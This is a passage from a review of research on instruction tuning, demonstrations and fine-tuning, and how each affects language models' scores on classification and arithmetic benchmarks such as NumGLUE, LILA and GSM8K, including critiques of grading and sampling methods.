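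They also compared the tuned model with a program that picks a permitted label at random. On the classification tasks, the untuned model gave a permitted label only 27 percent of the time and got 13 percent right. After tuning on a single item per task, it gave a permitted label 97 percent of the time and got 43 percent right, about the same as the random program's 42.6 percent. With 200 items per task the model reached 52 percent, but random guessing would have achieved most of that improvement over the untuned model.

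The results in Natural Instructions, by Mishra and colleagues, weakly suggest the same effect. BART scored 7 on new classification tasks when given a one-sentence command, and 50 when given the full definition as well. A definition normally names the labels, which may explain most of the gain.

The random program is strong evidence that format explains much of the gain on classification tasks when there is little training data. The experiments with altered instructions are weaker evidence. When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions, the prompts still contained two correct examples, and when they used wrong examples, the prompts still contained the full definition, so the model may have inferred the task from whichever part was intact. Even a person who understood the definition perfectly would do only slightly worse without it if the examples also conveyed the task.

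Kung and Peng also report evidence against a purely format-based explanation. When they forced T0 to choose among the permitted labels, which ruled out badly formatted answers, its score on the classification tasks rose from 34 to 51.3 percent, almost 9 points better than guessing. They did not apply the same restriction to an untuned model, so it is unclear how much of this lead came from the tuning.

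Webson and colleagues had already made a comparison of that kind on other datasets. They scored both T0 and its untuned base model by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. T0 was clearly ahead on every held-out dataset, and this lead cannot be explained by the base model answering in the wrong format. The method is still imperfect, because an untuned model may favour one label whatever the question.

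The type of training seems to matter as well. Alpaca is a model with 7 billion weights, tuned on a wide range of instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions from tasks with free-form answers, Alpaca's score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 even though the prompt still contained an example, so it was using the definitions. LLaMA, the model Alpaca was based on, lost only about 3 points without definitions after it had been trained on Natural Instructions without them. Kung and Peng tested no model with more than 7 billion weights, and they note that larger models may behave differently.

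The guessing result does not transfer directly to mathematics. A classification task may have only two or three labels, so a model can often guess the right one, but it can almost never guess the answer to a word problem. Learning the format alone would therefore help a model only with problems it could already solve.

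## Instructions, examples and fine-tuning compared on numerical tasks

The tests of FLAN and T0 never treated arithmetic as an unseen task, so they could not show whether instructions help with it. Two benchmarks, *NUMGLUE* (Mishra, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) and *LĪLA* (Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues, 2022), come closer to showing this because they compare instructions, demonstrations and fine-tuning on the same numerical problems. Swaroop Mishra was the first author of both papers and of the Natural Instructions paper.

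The 2022 scores are out of date, but it is still useful to see how they changed when the researchers changed the prompt or the training. With demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 0.11 out of 1 on the GSM8K problems in LILA, while *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) puts frontier models above 95 percent on GSM8K. The best model in the NumGLUE paper scored 48.8 out of 100. *ChunkFT* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning with less memory, reports 66.4 on NumGLUE for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, though it may not mark answers in the same way.

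### NumGLUE

NumGLUE has about 100,000 questions in eight tasks. All of them need only simple arithmetic or comparison, but they put it in different settings:

| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts and arithmetic | 404 | How many faces do 10 dice have? |
| Science facts and arithmetic | 1,620 | How much hydrogen does it take to make 10 units of water? |
| Comparing quantities | 807 | Which feels more gravity, a 40 g golf ball or a 150 g baseball? |
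| Filling in a blank | 1,100 | Joe had 50 toy cars and gave away 12. He has __ left. |
| Reading, with a number as the answer | 54,212 | How many counties did the state add in 1887? |
| Reading, with words as the answer | 32,724 | Which player kicked the shortest field goal? |
| Inference about quantities | 9,702 | Does "a 3-hour ride" imply "a ride of more than 1 hour"? |
| Word problems | 1,266 | Joe had 50 toy cars and gave away 12. How many are left? |

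Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version of it, both with 175 billion weights. They gave the models no demonstrations, demonstrations from the same task as the question, or demonstrations mixed from all eight tasks. In both few-shot settings they used as many demonstrations as would fit and averaged over five random selections. The scores are F1 out of 100. The last two columns average the five tasks that ask for a number and the three that ask for words or a label:

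| Model and prompt | All eight tasks | Number answers | Word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no demonstrations | 4.9 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, no demonstrations | 8.1 | 2.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3, mixed demonstrations | 12.5 | 3.0 | 28.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, mixed demonstrations | 15.1 | 3.6 | 34.3 |
| GPT-3, same-task demonstrations | 37.4 | 35.2 | 41.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, same-task demonstrations | 35.9 | 31.6 | 43.0 |
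| Random guessing | 10.6 | 0.2 | 27.8 |
| People | 95.2 | 94.3 | 96.8 |

Without demonstrations, both models did worse than guessing on the comparison task. The answer is always one of two options, and picking one at random scores 47, but GPT-3 scored 11 and the instruction-tuned version 7. Because these scores are so far below chance, they mainly reflect answers in the wrong form.

Instruction tuning raised the zero-shot average by about 3 points, and nearly all of that gain came from two tasks with word answers, reading and inference. On the tasks with number answers, the average rose from 1.0 to 2.4. With same-task demonstrations, the instruction-tuned model scored slightly lower. This comparison therefore shows hardly any sign that instruction tuning helped with arithmetic.

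The type of demonstration mattered far more. GPT-3 scored 40 on word problems after demonstrations of word problems, 4 after mixed demonstrations and 2 after none. Its weights were the same each time, so it could already do the arithmetic needed to score 40, but the mixed demonstrations didn't elicit it. Mixed demonstrations provided a good part of the benefit of same-task demonstrations when the answers were words, but almost none when they were numbers. This suggests that demonstrations mostly identified the task, which fits Pan and colleagues' idea of task recognition.

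Another possible reason for the drop is that a prompt covering eight tasks has room for fewer demonstrations of the relevant one, especially when two of the tasks include whole passages. The irrelevant demonstrations may also have misled the model, for example into answering a word problem with a name. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

GPT-3 still lost points for format even when it was given demonstrations from the same task. Mishra and colleagues examined its errors on 50 questions per task and found that 56 percent were wrong calculations, while 34 percent were correct answers followed by unnecessary text, which lowers the F1 score.

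### Fine-tuning on NumGLUE

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned Ex-NumNet, a smaller system that extends an existing model for numerical reading questions. It averaged 43.4 when they trained a separate copy for each task and 46.8 when they trained one copy on all eight. Another version, which looked up facts in a small knowledge base for the three tasks that most needed them, reached 48.8.

Most of the gain from joint training came from three tasks. Scores rose from 12.2 to 23.2 on word problems, from 22.2 to 31.4 on fill-in-the-blank questions, and from 50.8 to 58.0 on comparisons, while no other task changed by more than 2 points. The fill-in-the-blank questions are rewritten word problems, so training on one probably helped with the other. Because both tasks were in the training data, the result shows that training on related tasks together improves performance on them, but not that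 the model can do a numerical task it never trained on.

Ex-NumNet scored 0 on questions that combine everyday facts with arithmetic, whether it was trained on that task alone or on all eight. GPT-3 scored 44 from a prompt. A few hundred training questions can't cover every fact the test might require, such as how many faces a die has or how many hands a person has, but GPT-3's pretraining data included such facts.

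The researchers could fine-tune only a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. After training on all eight tasks, it averaged 32.7, less than the full GPT-3 scored with same-task demonstrations. The fine-tuned model was much better at comparisons (71.2 against 46) and much worse at word problems (14.2 against 40). But the full model was 13 times larger, so we can't tell from these figures whether prompting or fine-tuning works better.

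### LILA and its instructions

LILA combines NumGLUE with 19 other sources and has about 134,000 questions. Mishra and colleagues sorted the questions in four ways: by branch of mathematics (nine tasks, from basic arithmetic to linear algebra), complexity of language (three), question format (five) and background knowledge required (six). This gives 23 overlapping tasks. The kite problem, for instance, would belong to the tasks for multiplication and division, simple language, free answers and no outside knowledge.

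Each of the 44 datasets comes with an instruction made up of a task definition, a short prompt and some examples. In one basic arithmetic dataset, the instruction is to add or subtract. Most questions also have a solution written as a Python program, which for the kite problem could be as short as `print(48 + 48 // 2)`. The researchers generated many of the programs automatically from existing annotations and paid people with some programming experience to write others.

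To test generalisation, they randomly set aside some of the datasets within each task. A model might be trained on GSM8K and several other sets of word problems, then tested on SVAMP, which it has not seen. This is "unseen" in the second sense, the same skill in another dataset. It is a less demanding test than FLAN's, which held out whole types of task.

Instructions hardly changed GPT-3's average F1 score (out of 1), while three demonstrations raised it by about 0.24. Without demonstrations, the model scored 0.148 with no instruction and 0.156 with one. With three demonstrations, it scored 0.396 without the instruction and 0.390 with it. The "GPT-3" in this experiment was text-davinci-002, which was already instruction-tuned, so unfamiliarity with instructions is a poor explanation for their small effect.

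The content of the instructions may explain more, since they described a task that a question like "How many kites does it sell in the two months?" already makes fairly clear. The prompt "Let's think step by step", from Kojima and colleagues, didn't describe the task, but it helped the same model a great deal on GSM8K by making it write out its steps.

### Bhāskara

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights whose pretraining data included code. They trained 23 separate copies, one per task, and a single copy on all the tasks, which they named Bhāskara after the author of the treatise. They made versions that state the answer and versions that write a program, which a computer then runs. The table also includes GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, both with as many demonstrations as would fit:

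| Model | Output | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 separate GPT-Neo models | Answer | 0.204 | 0.177 |
| Bhāskara | Answer | 0.252 | 0.268 |
| 23 separate GPT-Neo models | Program | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Bhāskara | Program | 0.480 | 0.448 |
| GPT-3 with demonstrations | Answer | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Codex with demonstrations | Program | 0.604 | 0.586 |

Training on all the tasks together raised the program-writing score by 0.086 on familiar datasets and by 0.210 on held-out ones. Bhāskara's gains came from the mixture of problems rather than from instructions. Another version of the paper, *Lila* (2022), states that fine-tuning with instructions brought no benefit. The best model trained with instructions scored 0.133, and the worst multi-task model trained without them scored 0.290. That gap is so large that something may have gone wrong in the training, so it is weak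 evidence that instructions do harm. Part of the gain could also come from the amount of data, since the shared model trained on far more than most of the separate ones.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In algebra, Bhāskara's score for programs fell from 0.473 on familiar datasets to 0.007 on held-out ones, and in statistics it fell from 0.947 to 0.164. Many of the familiar problems came from templates, and a model can learn to write the right program for a template without learning to solve a differently worded problem. The held-out statistics set may also be harder, since Codex's score fell from 0.650 to 0.200 there. But in calculus, Bhāskara's score rose from 0.495 to 0.805.

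Some of the held-out datasets may not have been new to Bhāskara. Because the 23 tasks overlap, a dataset that LILA holds out of one task can be training data for another. The held-out calculus set, for example, is listed as training data for the free-answer and mathematical-formula tasks. Unless the researchers removed such sets before training, the shared model had already been trained on problems from the same source. The separate calculus model, which scored 0.334, had not. This would also explain why the shared model could do better on a "held-out" set than on a familiar one.

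Mishra and colleagues make a stronger claim about question formats. They report that the multi-task model, Bhāskara, did better on held-out tasks (0.404) than on familiar ones (0.372), but these figures match the averages for the separate models in their main results. Bhāskara's own averages are nearly equal, at about 0.55 and 0.54. The two averages also cover different tasks, because two of the five formats have no held-out datasets. The other three include multiple choice, on which Bhāskara scored 0.888.

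To test whether Bhāskara was a better starting point for further training, the researchers separately fine-tuned both it and the original GPT-Neo on data from the held-out sets. With all of that data, Bhāskara led by 4.0 points out of 100 when stating answers and by 2.4 when writing programs. With 40 percent of the data, it led by 1.2 points on answers but trailed by 4.9 on programs. Earlier training on other mathematics helped little once a model could train on the new datasets directly.

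On held-out datasets, Codex and GPT-3 received demonstrations from other datasets within the same task, and neither model's average fell much. In NumGLUE, by contrast, demonstrations from other tasks were nearly useless for numerical answers. The two results are not strictly comparable because the test problems differ. Together, though, they suggest that a demonstration has to show a similar kind of problem to the question but doesn't have to come from the same dataset.

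All these scores are approximate. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that F1 probably overstates the models' performance because it gives partial credit. Because of the cost, they scored GPT-3 and Codex on only 100 examples, while they scored the fine-tuned models on the full tests. A score of 0.60 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.05, several times larger than the effect of the instructions.

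### Writing a program or stating the answer

The clearest result in LILA is that Bhāskara scored higher when it wrote programs (0.480) than when it stated answers directly (0.252), with the same base model and the same problems. For a question about a mall that sold 1,346 ear muffs before December and 6,444 during it, the model's direct answer was 1,346, a number copied from the question, but its program gave the correct total of 7,790. For a school play with 20 student tickets at $6 and 12 adult tickets at $8, its direct answer was 48, while its program gave the correct answer of 216.

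When the model writes a program, the computer does the calculation. The model still has to choose the right operations, but it doesn't have to carry digits or keep track of intermediate results. This helps most when the calculation is long and a library function exists for it. In linear algebra, programs raised the score from 0.240 to 0.808, partly because the model could call a function for the determinant of a matrix. In statistics, they raised it from 0.115 to 0.947.

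Geometry was the exception among the branches of mathematics, with scores of 0.297 for answers and 0.079 for programs. About 10 percent of Bhāskara's programs on familiar datasets failed to run, mostly because of syntax errors such as "2+3=5", which is not valid Python.

Codex's lead over GPT-3 is weaker evidence that writing programs helps, because the two models were trained differently. With no demonstrations or only one, GPT-3's direct answers beat Codex's programs. Codex moved ahead only with more demonstrations, probably because the example programs showed it what kind of output to produce.

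The form of the training answers still matters for newer models. *MathShikkha* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on Bangla mathematics problems, using either answers alone or written steps, and tested them on a different set of Bangla problems. Training on answers alone made three of the four worse than before fine-tuning. A Qwen model fell from 68.8 to 46.5 percent, but scored 66.7 percent after training on written steps. On problems like those in training, three of the models did about equally well with either format, so testing only on such problems would not have revealed the damage.

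### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

In both benchmarks, the prompted models were far larger than the fine-tuned ones. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by using one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for both methods. They either fine-tuned it on sets of invented facts or put the same facts in its prompt. The facts concerned fictional people or used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. For the largest set, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. They counted whichever of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

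Their main tests involve no numbers:

- **Reversed descriptions.** The training text gives the name of a fictional celebrity and then a description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name. With the text in its prompt the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, because it preferred other names that had followed a description in training.
- **Reversed comparisons.** From "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model has to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. The prompt was again better, but by less.
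- **Syllogisms.** If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave results somewhat better than chance, and the prompt gave much better ones.
- **A hierarchy of 110 categories.** This copies the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The prompt had a moderate advantage. When the training text gave only a category's parent and the test asked what followed from it, both methods did poorly.

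To remedy this, they put the training text in the prompt, asked the model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. In many of the tests, fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat putting the original text in the prompt. The original text already implied these consequences, but ordinary fine-tuning did not enable the model to use them.

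One preliminary experiment comes closer to mathematics. Lampinen and colleagues invented "derivatoids", which rewrite an expression by rules that look like calculus but aren't. An exponential such as 35^x becomes x^35, and sin becomes a made-up function called meep. For a product of u and v, the result is v × u + du × dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of the two parts. So 35^x × sin(x) becomes

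sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x)

The model had to learn this from examples and apply it to new combinations of functions. With few examples, it did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, while the results from the prompt hardly changed. The task is similar to an invented operation like a ◇ b, but it requires rewriting symbols rather than calculating. The researchers also scored answers by their overlap with the correct expression, so a partly wrong formula could still earn a good score.

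The remedy worked less well here. With eight training examples, adding a sentence that named the types of function involved helped when it came before each answer, but not when it came after. Sentences written by a language model did not help either. The benefit may therefore have come from having the model classify the problem before solving it, much as in a chain of thought.

For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items, 15 of them about mathematics, with five multiple-choice questions on each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights answered most questions correctly when the item was in the prompt, but did poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone. The researchers then had each model write questions about the item, answer them with the item in the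 prompt, and train on the questions and answers. For the larger models, this nearly closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting in mathematics and programming. This is good evidence that the method can work for a new numerical rule.

Fine-tuning worked only if the training text left out the definition. When Park and colleagues placed the definition before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing that they could use without it. This is because a model that sees the definition already gives the answer "28" a high probability, so the training loss is small and the weights barely change.

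Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with 18 open models. They invented simple grammars and gave each model the same sample strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. A model passed if it gave higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with one small mistake. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on the grammar the model had learned. The two methods did about equally well on altered versions of the grammar, and both succeeded only when the change was small.

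According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier comparisons conflicted partly because researchers used models of different sizes, gave the two methods unequal numbers of examples, or stopped fine-tuning too early. The kind of test probably matters as well. Ghosh and colleagues' models had to recognise more strings like those they had seen, which is close to what fine-tuning trains a model to do, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' model had to draw a conclusion that its training text never stated. A word problem can require either ability, depending on whether it follows a familiar pattern or requires applying a rule in a new way.

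## What general instruction tuning does to mathematical skill

Most instruction-tuning data is unrelated to mathematics and consists largely of requests for summaries, emails, translations and advice. But training on it adjusts the same weights that a model uses for mathematics, so it can raise or lower scores on word problems even when the data contains no mathematics.

### One model tuned on twelve datasets

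In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned a separate copy of LLaMA, an open base model from Meta, on each of twelve instruction datasets. Each copy had 13 billion weights and was tested on GSM8K with eight worked demonstrations in the prompt. The untuned model scored 14.5 percent.

| Training dataset | Who or what wrote the answers | Average answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
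| Super-NaturalInstructions | Existing language datasets | 38.7 | 4.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | A GPT-3 series model | 23.6 | 8.0 |
| Alpaca | A GPT-3 series model | 64.6 | 9.5 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 10.0 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 11.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | A GPT-3 series model | 67.8 | 13.5 |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 16.5 |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 18.0 |
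| Flan V2 | Existing language datasets | 31.2 | 20.0 |
| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 357.8 | 27.0 |
| Chain-of-thought set | Existing datasets, with steps written by people | 53.2 | 40.0 |

Half of the datasets raised the score and half lowered it, although Wang and colleagues write that most of them lowered it. Many of the changes are too small to interpret, because the researchers used only 200 of the 1,319 test problems to save time. Each problem is therefore worth half a point, and a score of 14.5 percent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Compared with the untuned model, the copy tuned on Open Assistant solved one more problem, the Alpaca copy ten fewer, and the Flan V2 copy eleven more, and all three differences could be due to chance. The clearest changes are the fall with Super-NaturalInstructions, an enlarged version of Natural Instructions, and the rises with ShareGPT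 and the chain-of-thought set.

LLaMA with 7 billion weights scored 10.0 percent before instruction tuning. Its score fell to 4.5 percent after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, rose to 27.5 percent with the chain-of-thought set, and barely changed with ShareGPT, at 9.5 percent.

### Short answers and worked steps

Wang and colleagues suggest that the declines in mathematical skill are a kind of forgetting. Many of the datasets contain few or no worked solutions, so a model tuned on them may stop writing out steps, even when the demonstrations in its prompt include them.

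The best evidence for this comes from another test, BIG-Bench Hard. Before tuning, LLaMA with 7 billion weights scored 32.2 percent when answering directly and 33.0 percent with written steps. After tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 37.4 percent answering directly but only 3.3 percent with written steps. The model could still do these tasks, and the tuning had damaged only its response to step-by-step prompts. The 13-billion version fits this pattern less well, because its scores fell sharply with both kinds of prompt.

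Answer length explains much less. The chain-of-thought set and Baize have answers of almost the same average length, yet their GSM8K scores are 30 points apart. Open Assistant's answers are four times as long as those in the chain-of-thought set, but training on them made no difference to the score. GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's 52,002 instructions with longer answers from GPT-4, and its score was 7 points higher than Alpaca's, but those answers were probably also better.

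The content of the longer answers seems to matter more. Longpre and colleagues trained a small T5 model on an equal mixture of six sources and removed one source at a time. They tested it on five datasets that require written steps, three of which are sets of word problems. Removing the chain-of-thought data lowered the average score from 41.4 to 29.1, while removing any other source changed it by less than 3 points.

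The score of 40.0 with the chain-of-thought set is weak evidence that skill carries over from other subjects, because the set very probably includes GSM8K's own training problems. Wang and colleagues identify the set in an appendix as the chain-of-thought part of the Flan Collection, without listing its datasets. *Orca* (2023), which describes a model trained partly on the same data, counts 18 tasks in it, including mathematical word problems. Longpre and colleagues describe only MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard as held out from the collection and list GSM8K separately. The test problems would still have been new to the model, but of a familiar type.

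Flan V2 includes a small amount of the same chain-of-thought data, which may explain why it did better than its short answers would suggest. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, used FLAN data without the chain-of-thought set, only question answering and multiple choice. They tuned base models with about 7 to 9 billion weights on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and report results for ten of the models. Tuning on FLAN lowered most scores, while tuning on two mathematical datasets raised scores on GSM8K and MATH.

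Tuning on Alpaca generally helped in these experiments, though it had not helped LLaMA on GSM8K. The prompts may explain the difference. Harada and colleagues tested without demonstrations, so some of the tuned models' advantage could come from having been trained to respond to a question on its own. Wang and colleagues gave the untuned LLaMA eight demonstrations, which already showed how to respond.

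A model that answers general requests well isn't necessarily good at mathematics. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each 13-billion-parameter model's answers to general requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The copy tuned on the chain-of-thought set won only 6.0 percent of the comparisons, though it had the best GSM8K score of the twelve. The copy tuned on GPT4-Alpaca won 63.1 percent, but its GSM8K score was barely above the untuned model's.

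### Adding code to the instructions

A program sets out a calculation in order, so training on code might help a model reason even when it answers in words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with ShareGPT in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*. They kept the first exchange of each conversation and had ChatGPT sort the resulting 45,742 examples by subject. It labelled 10,196 as code and 1,481 as mathematics. They discarded the mathematics and built three equal-sized training sets, one with no code, one with half code and one with only code.

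Researchers tuned six families of base model on each training set and averaged the scores over twelve reasoning tests. Code helped in every family. The average for Mistral, with 7 billion weights, rose from 42.0 percent with no code to 52.3 percent with only code, while Llama 3 gained at most 1.5 points.

These averages hide a different result for mathematics. Only four of the twelve tests are sets of word problems. The others include joining the first letters of names, reversing lists and following simple logical rules. On the word problems, the versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 with 13 billion weights got these percentages right:

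| Model and test | No code | Half code | Only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, GSM8K | 13.0 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 1, average of four tests | 31.5 | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 28.1 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2, average of four tests | 45.7 | 44.8 | 40.7 |

Replacing all the general text with code lowered both models' scores on all four tests. Replacing half of it made little difference on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied instructions are better preparation for word problems because these problems describe varied everyday situations.

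They also looked at 2,287 questions that Llama 1 got wrong after tuning on general text and right after tuning on code. In 81 percent of these, the correct answer contained no code, which they take as a sign of better reasoning. But the count leaves out questions that Llama 1 got right after tuning on text and wrong after tuning on code. On the word problems, these must have outnumbered the improvements, since the scores fell.

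Harada and colleagues report that code data did help with mathematics. They compared tuned models with untuned ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared code with an equal amount of general text and give no scores for untuned models. The two findings can both be true if tuning on code is better than no tuning but worse than tuning on ordinary conversation.

### Eight base models and their tuned versions

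The base models of 2023 were weak at mathematics, and later ones are much stronger. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight newer base models with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. The models range from 0.6 billion to a trillion weights. The study measured pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is correct.

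The tests included GSM8K, MATH-500 and MedCalc, a set of about a thousand clinical calculations of 55 kinds. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in points. The two MATH-500 columns come from different grading programs applied to the same tests.

| Model | GSM8K, no demonstrations | GSM8K, eight demonstrations | MATH-500, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify | MedCalc, no demonstrations |
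|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | −1.7 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.2 | −12.3 |
| SmolLM, 3 billion | −14.5 | −3.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 | −22.6 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | +5.2 | +7.4 | +38.2 | +30.6 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −29.7 | +3.1 | −12.4 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | −30.7 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −0.8 | −9.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | −32.7 | −3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +5.4 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
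| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | −31.2 | −2.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −6.1 |

Without demonstrations, seven of the eight tuned models did worse on GSM8K than their base models, and the tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 32.67 points lower. With eight worked demonstrations, most of the gaps nearly closed. On MATH-500, tuning raised the small models' scores substantially, from 29.0 to 67.2 percent for Llama 3 with 3 billion weights and from 72.0 to 86.2 percent for SmolLM. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on demonstrations to perform well, and that the benefits of tuning often disappear on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

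### Twenty attempts that were not alike

The base and tuned models made their 20 attempts differently. For a base model, the program took the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each one with the most probable text, which often gives several different answers.

For a tuned model, the program sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, then scales the results to add up to 1. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first starts out 1.5 times as likely as the second, and at a temperature of 0.05 it becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely. The 20 attempts will therefore often be almost identical.

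Varied attempts raise a model's pass@20 score. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each of 20 independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If all 20 attempts are identical, the chance stays at 10 percent. The base models' openings are not independent, so their advantage was smaller than this, but the test clearly favoured them. Munjal and colleagues leave sampling the tuned models in the same way to future work.

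Sampling can't fully explain the GSM8K deficit. At the same low temperature, the five largest tuned models scored between 91.5 and 97.4 percent with demonstrations and between 58.2 and 69.9 percent without them.

### Could the grading explain the deficit?

These zero-shot scores are hard to believe as measures of skill. The tuned Kimi K2 solved 67.6 percent of GSM8K's school problems but 94.2 percent of the much harder problems in MATH-500. The tuned Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion weights scored higher on GSM8K, at 84.8 percent. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 differ enormously in size, yet they scored within 3 points of one another. A fault in the test is a more likely explanation for this pattern than four equal losses of ability.

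The most likely fault is in how the program obtained the answers. Tuned models had to return their reasoning and their answer as two labelled fields in JSON, a strict data format, and a repair program fixed stray or missing braces. Base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out the first final answer. So a tuned model could lose credit for a correct solution if it put the wrong thing in the answer field, such as a sentence where the grader expected a number. Because its 20 attempts were nearly identical, it would make the same mistake each time. Demonstrations could prevent the mistake by showing what to write, which would explain why eight of them removed most of the deficit.

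The prompt for tuned models also included an odd instruction, to "generate the required score", which suits a clinical calculation better than an ordinary math problem.

Munjal and colleagues do not report inspecting the failed GSM8K answers, so this explanation is an inference. The strict format could also have disrupted the reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues found that strong tuned models needed no demonstrations on GSM8K once the program read the boxed answer, which also suggests that the deficit is specific to this test.

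On MATH-500, the choice of grader clearly affected the results. The tuned Qwen3-14B trailed its base model by 10.8 points under the standard grader but by only 0.8 under Math-Verify. For Qwen3-8B, a 12.4-point gap disappeared under Math-Verify. Neither grader is fully reliable. Math-Verify rejected the correct answer "one quarter" because the model had used the command for a larger printed fraction, and both graders rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)".

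### Clinical calculations and altered problems

Six of the eight base models beat their tuned versions on MedCalc, but this may not mean that base models are better at calculating in an unfamiliar field. The same unequal sampling applies here, and it probably matters more because many clinical scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can include the right one by luck. The base Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights got 93 percent of the diagnosis questions right but only 5 percent of those about dates, which looks more like lucky guessing than medical skill.

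Kimi K2's scores fit this explanation. Its tuned version was 28 points worse on diagnosis but 11 points better on laboratory values, which are harder to guess.

Some of the MedCalc figures also look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM and the smaller Llama 3, the two models with the largest deficits in the table, have identical scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories. The base Qwen3-8B's scores without demonstrations are also all identical to those of the 0.6-billion-parameter base model with one demonstration. The clinical results are therefore poor evidence against instruction tuning.

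Munjal and colleagues also tested four of the tuned models on 279 competition problems that other researchers had altered so that the original method of solution no longer works. These are the percentages solved:

| Tuned model | MATH-500, standard grader | Altered, standard grader | MATH-500, Math-Verify | Altered, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.0 | 39.8 | 84.4 | 68.1 |
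| Llama 3, 70 billion | 59.8 | 22.2 | 56.8 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.2 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 94.2 | 76.3 | 88.6 | 64.9 |

All four models did much worse on the altered problems under either grader, although for Qwen3-14B the drop under one grader was less than half the drop under the other. These results don't show that instruction tuning caused the drops, because the paper gives no scores for base models on these problems, and those scores might have fallen just as far. The altered problems may also be harder.

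### Adding skill, exposing it or hiding it

The most useful numbers in the 2026 comparison are the MATH-500 scores from Math-Verify. Tuned models with 3 billion weights or fewer gained 5 to 31 points. For models with 8 billion or more, the differences ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of up to about 2 points.

The gain for the smaller Llama 3 is probably real, because its base version solved only about half as many problems as the tuned version, even with 20 varied attempts and a separate model to extract its answers. But the developers' tuning may well have included a lot of mathematics, and Munjal and colleagues did not separate the effects of its parts. Factors other than size also matter. The base Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights scored 73.8 percent, far above the 53.2 percent of the base Llama 3 with 70 billion, so it had less room to improve.

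Pretraining also affects how much a model gets from the same instructions. Wang and colleagues tuned four base models, each with about 7 billion weights, on one mixture of seven datasets. The models are in order of how much text their developers had pretrained them on:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 3.5 | 16.0 |
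| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | 2 trillion | 12.0 | 37.0 |

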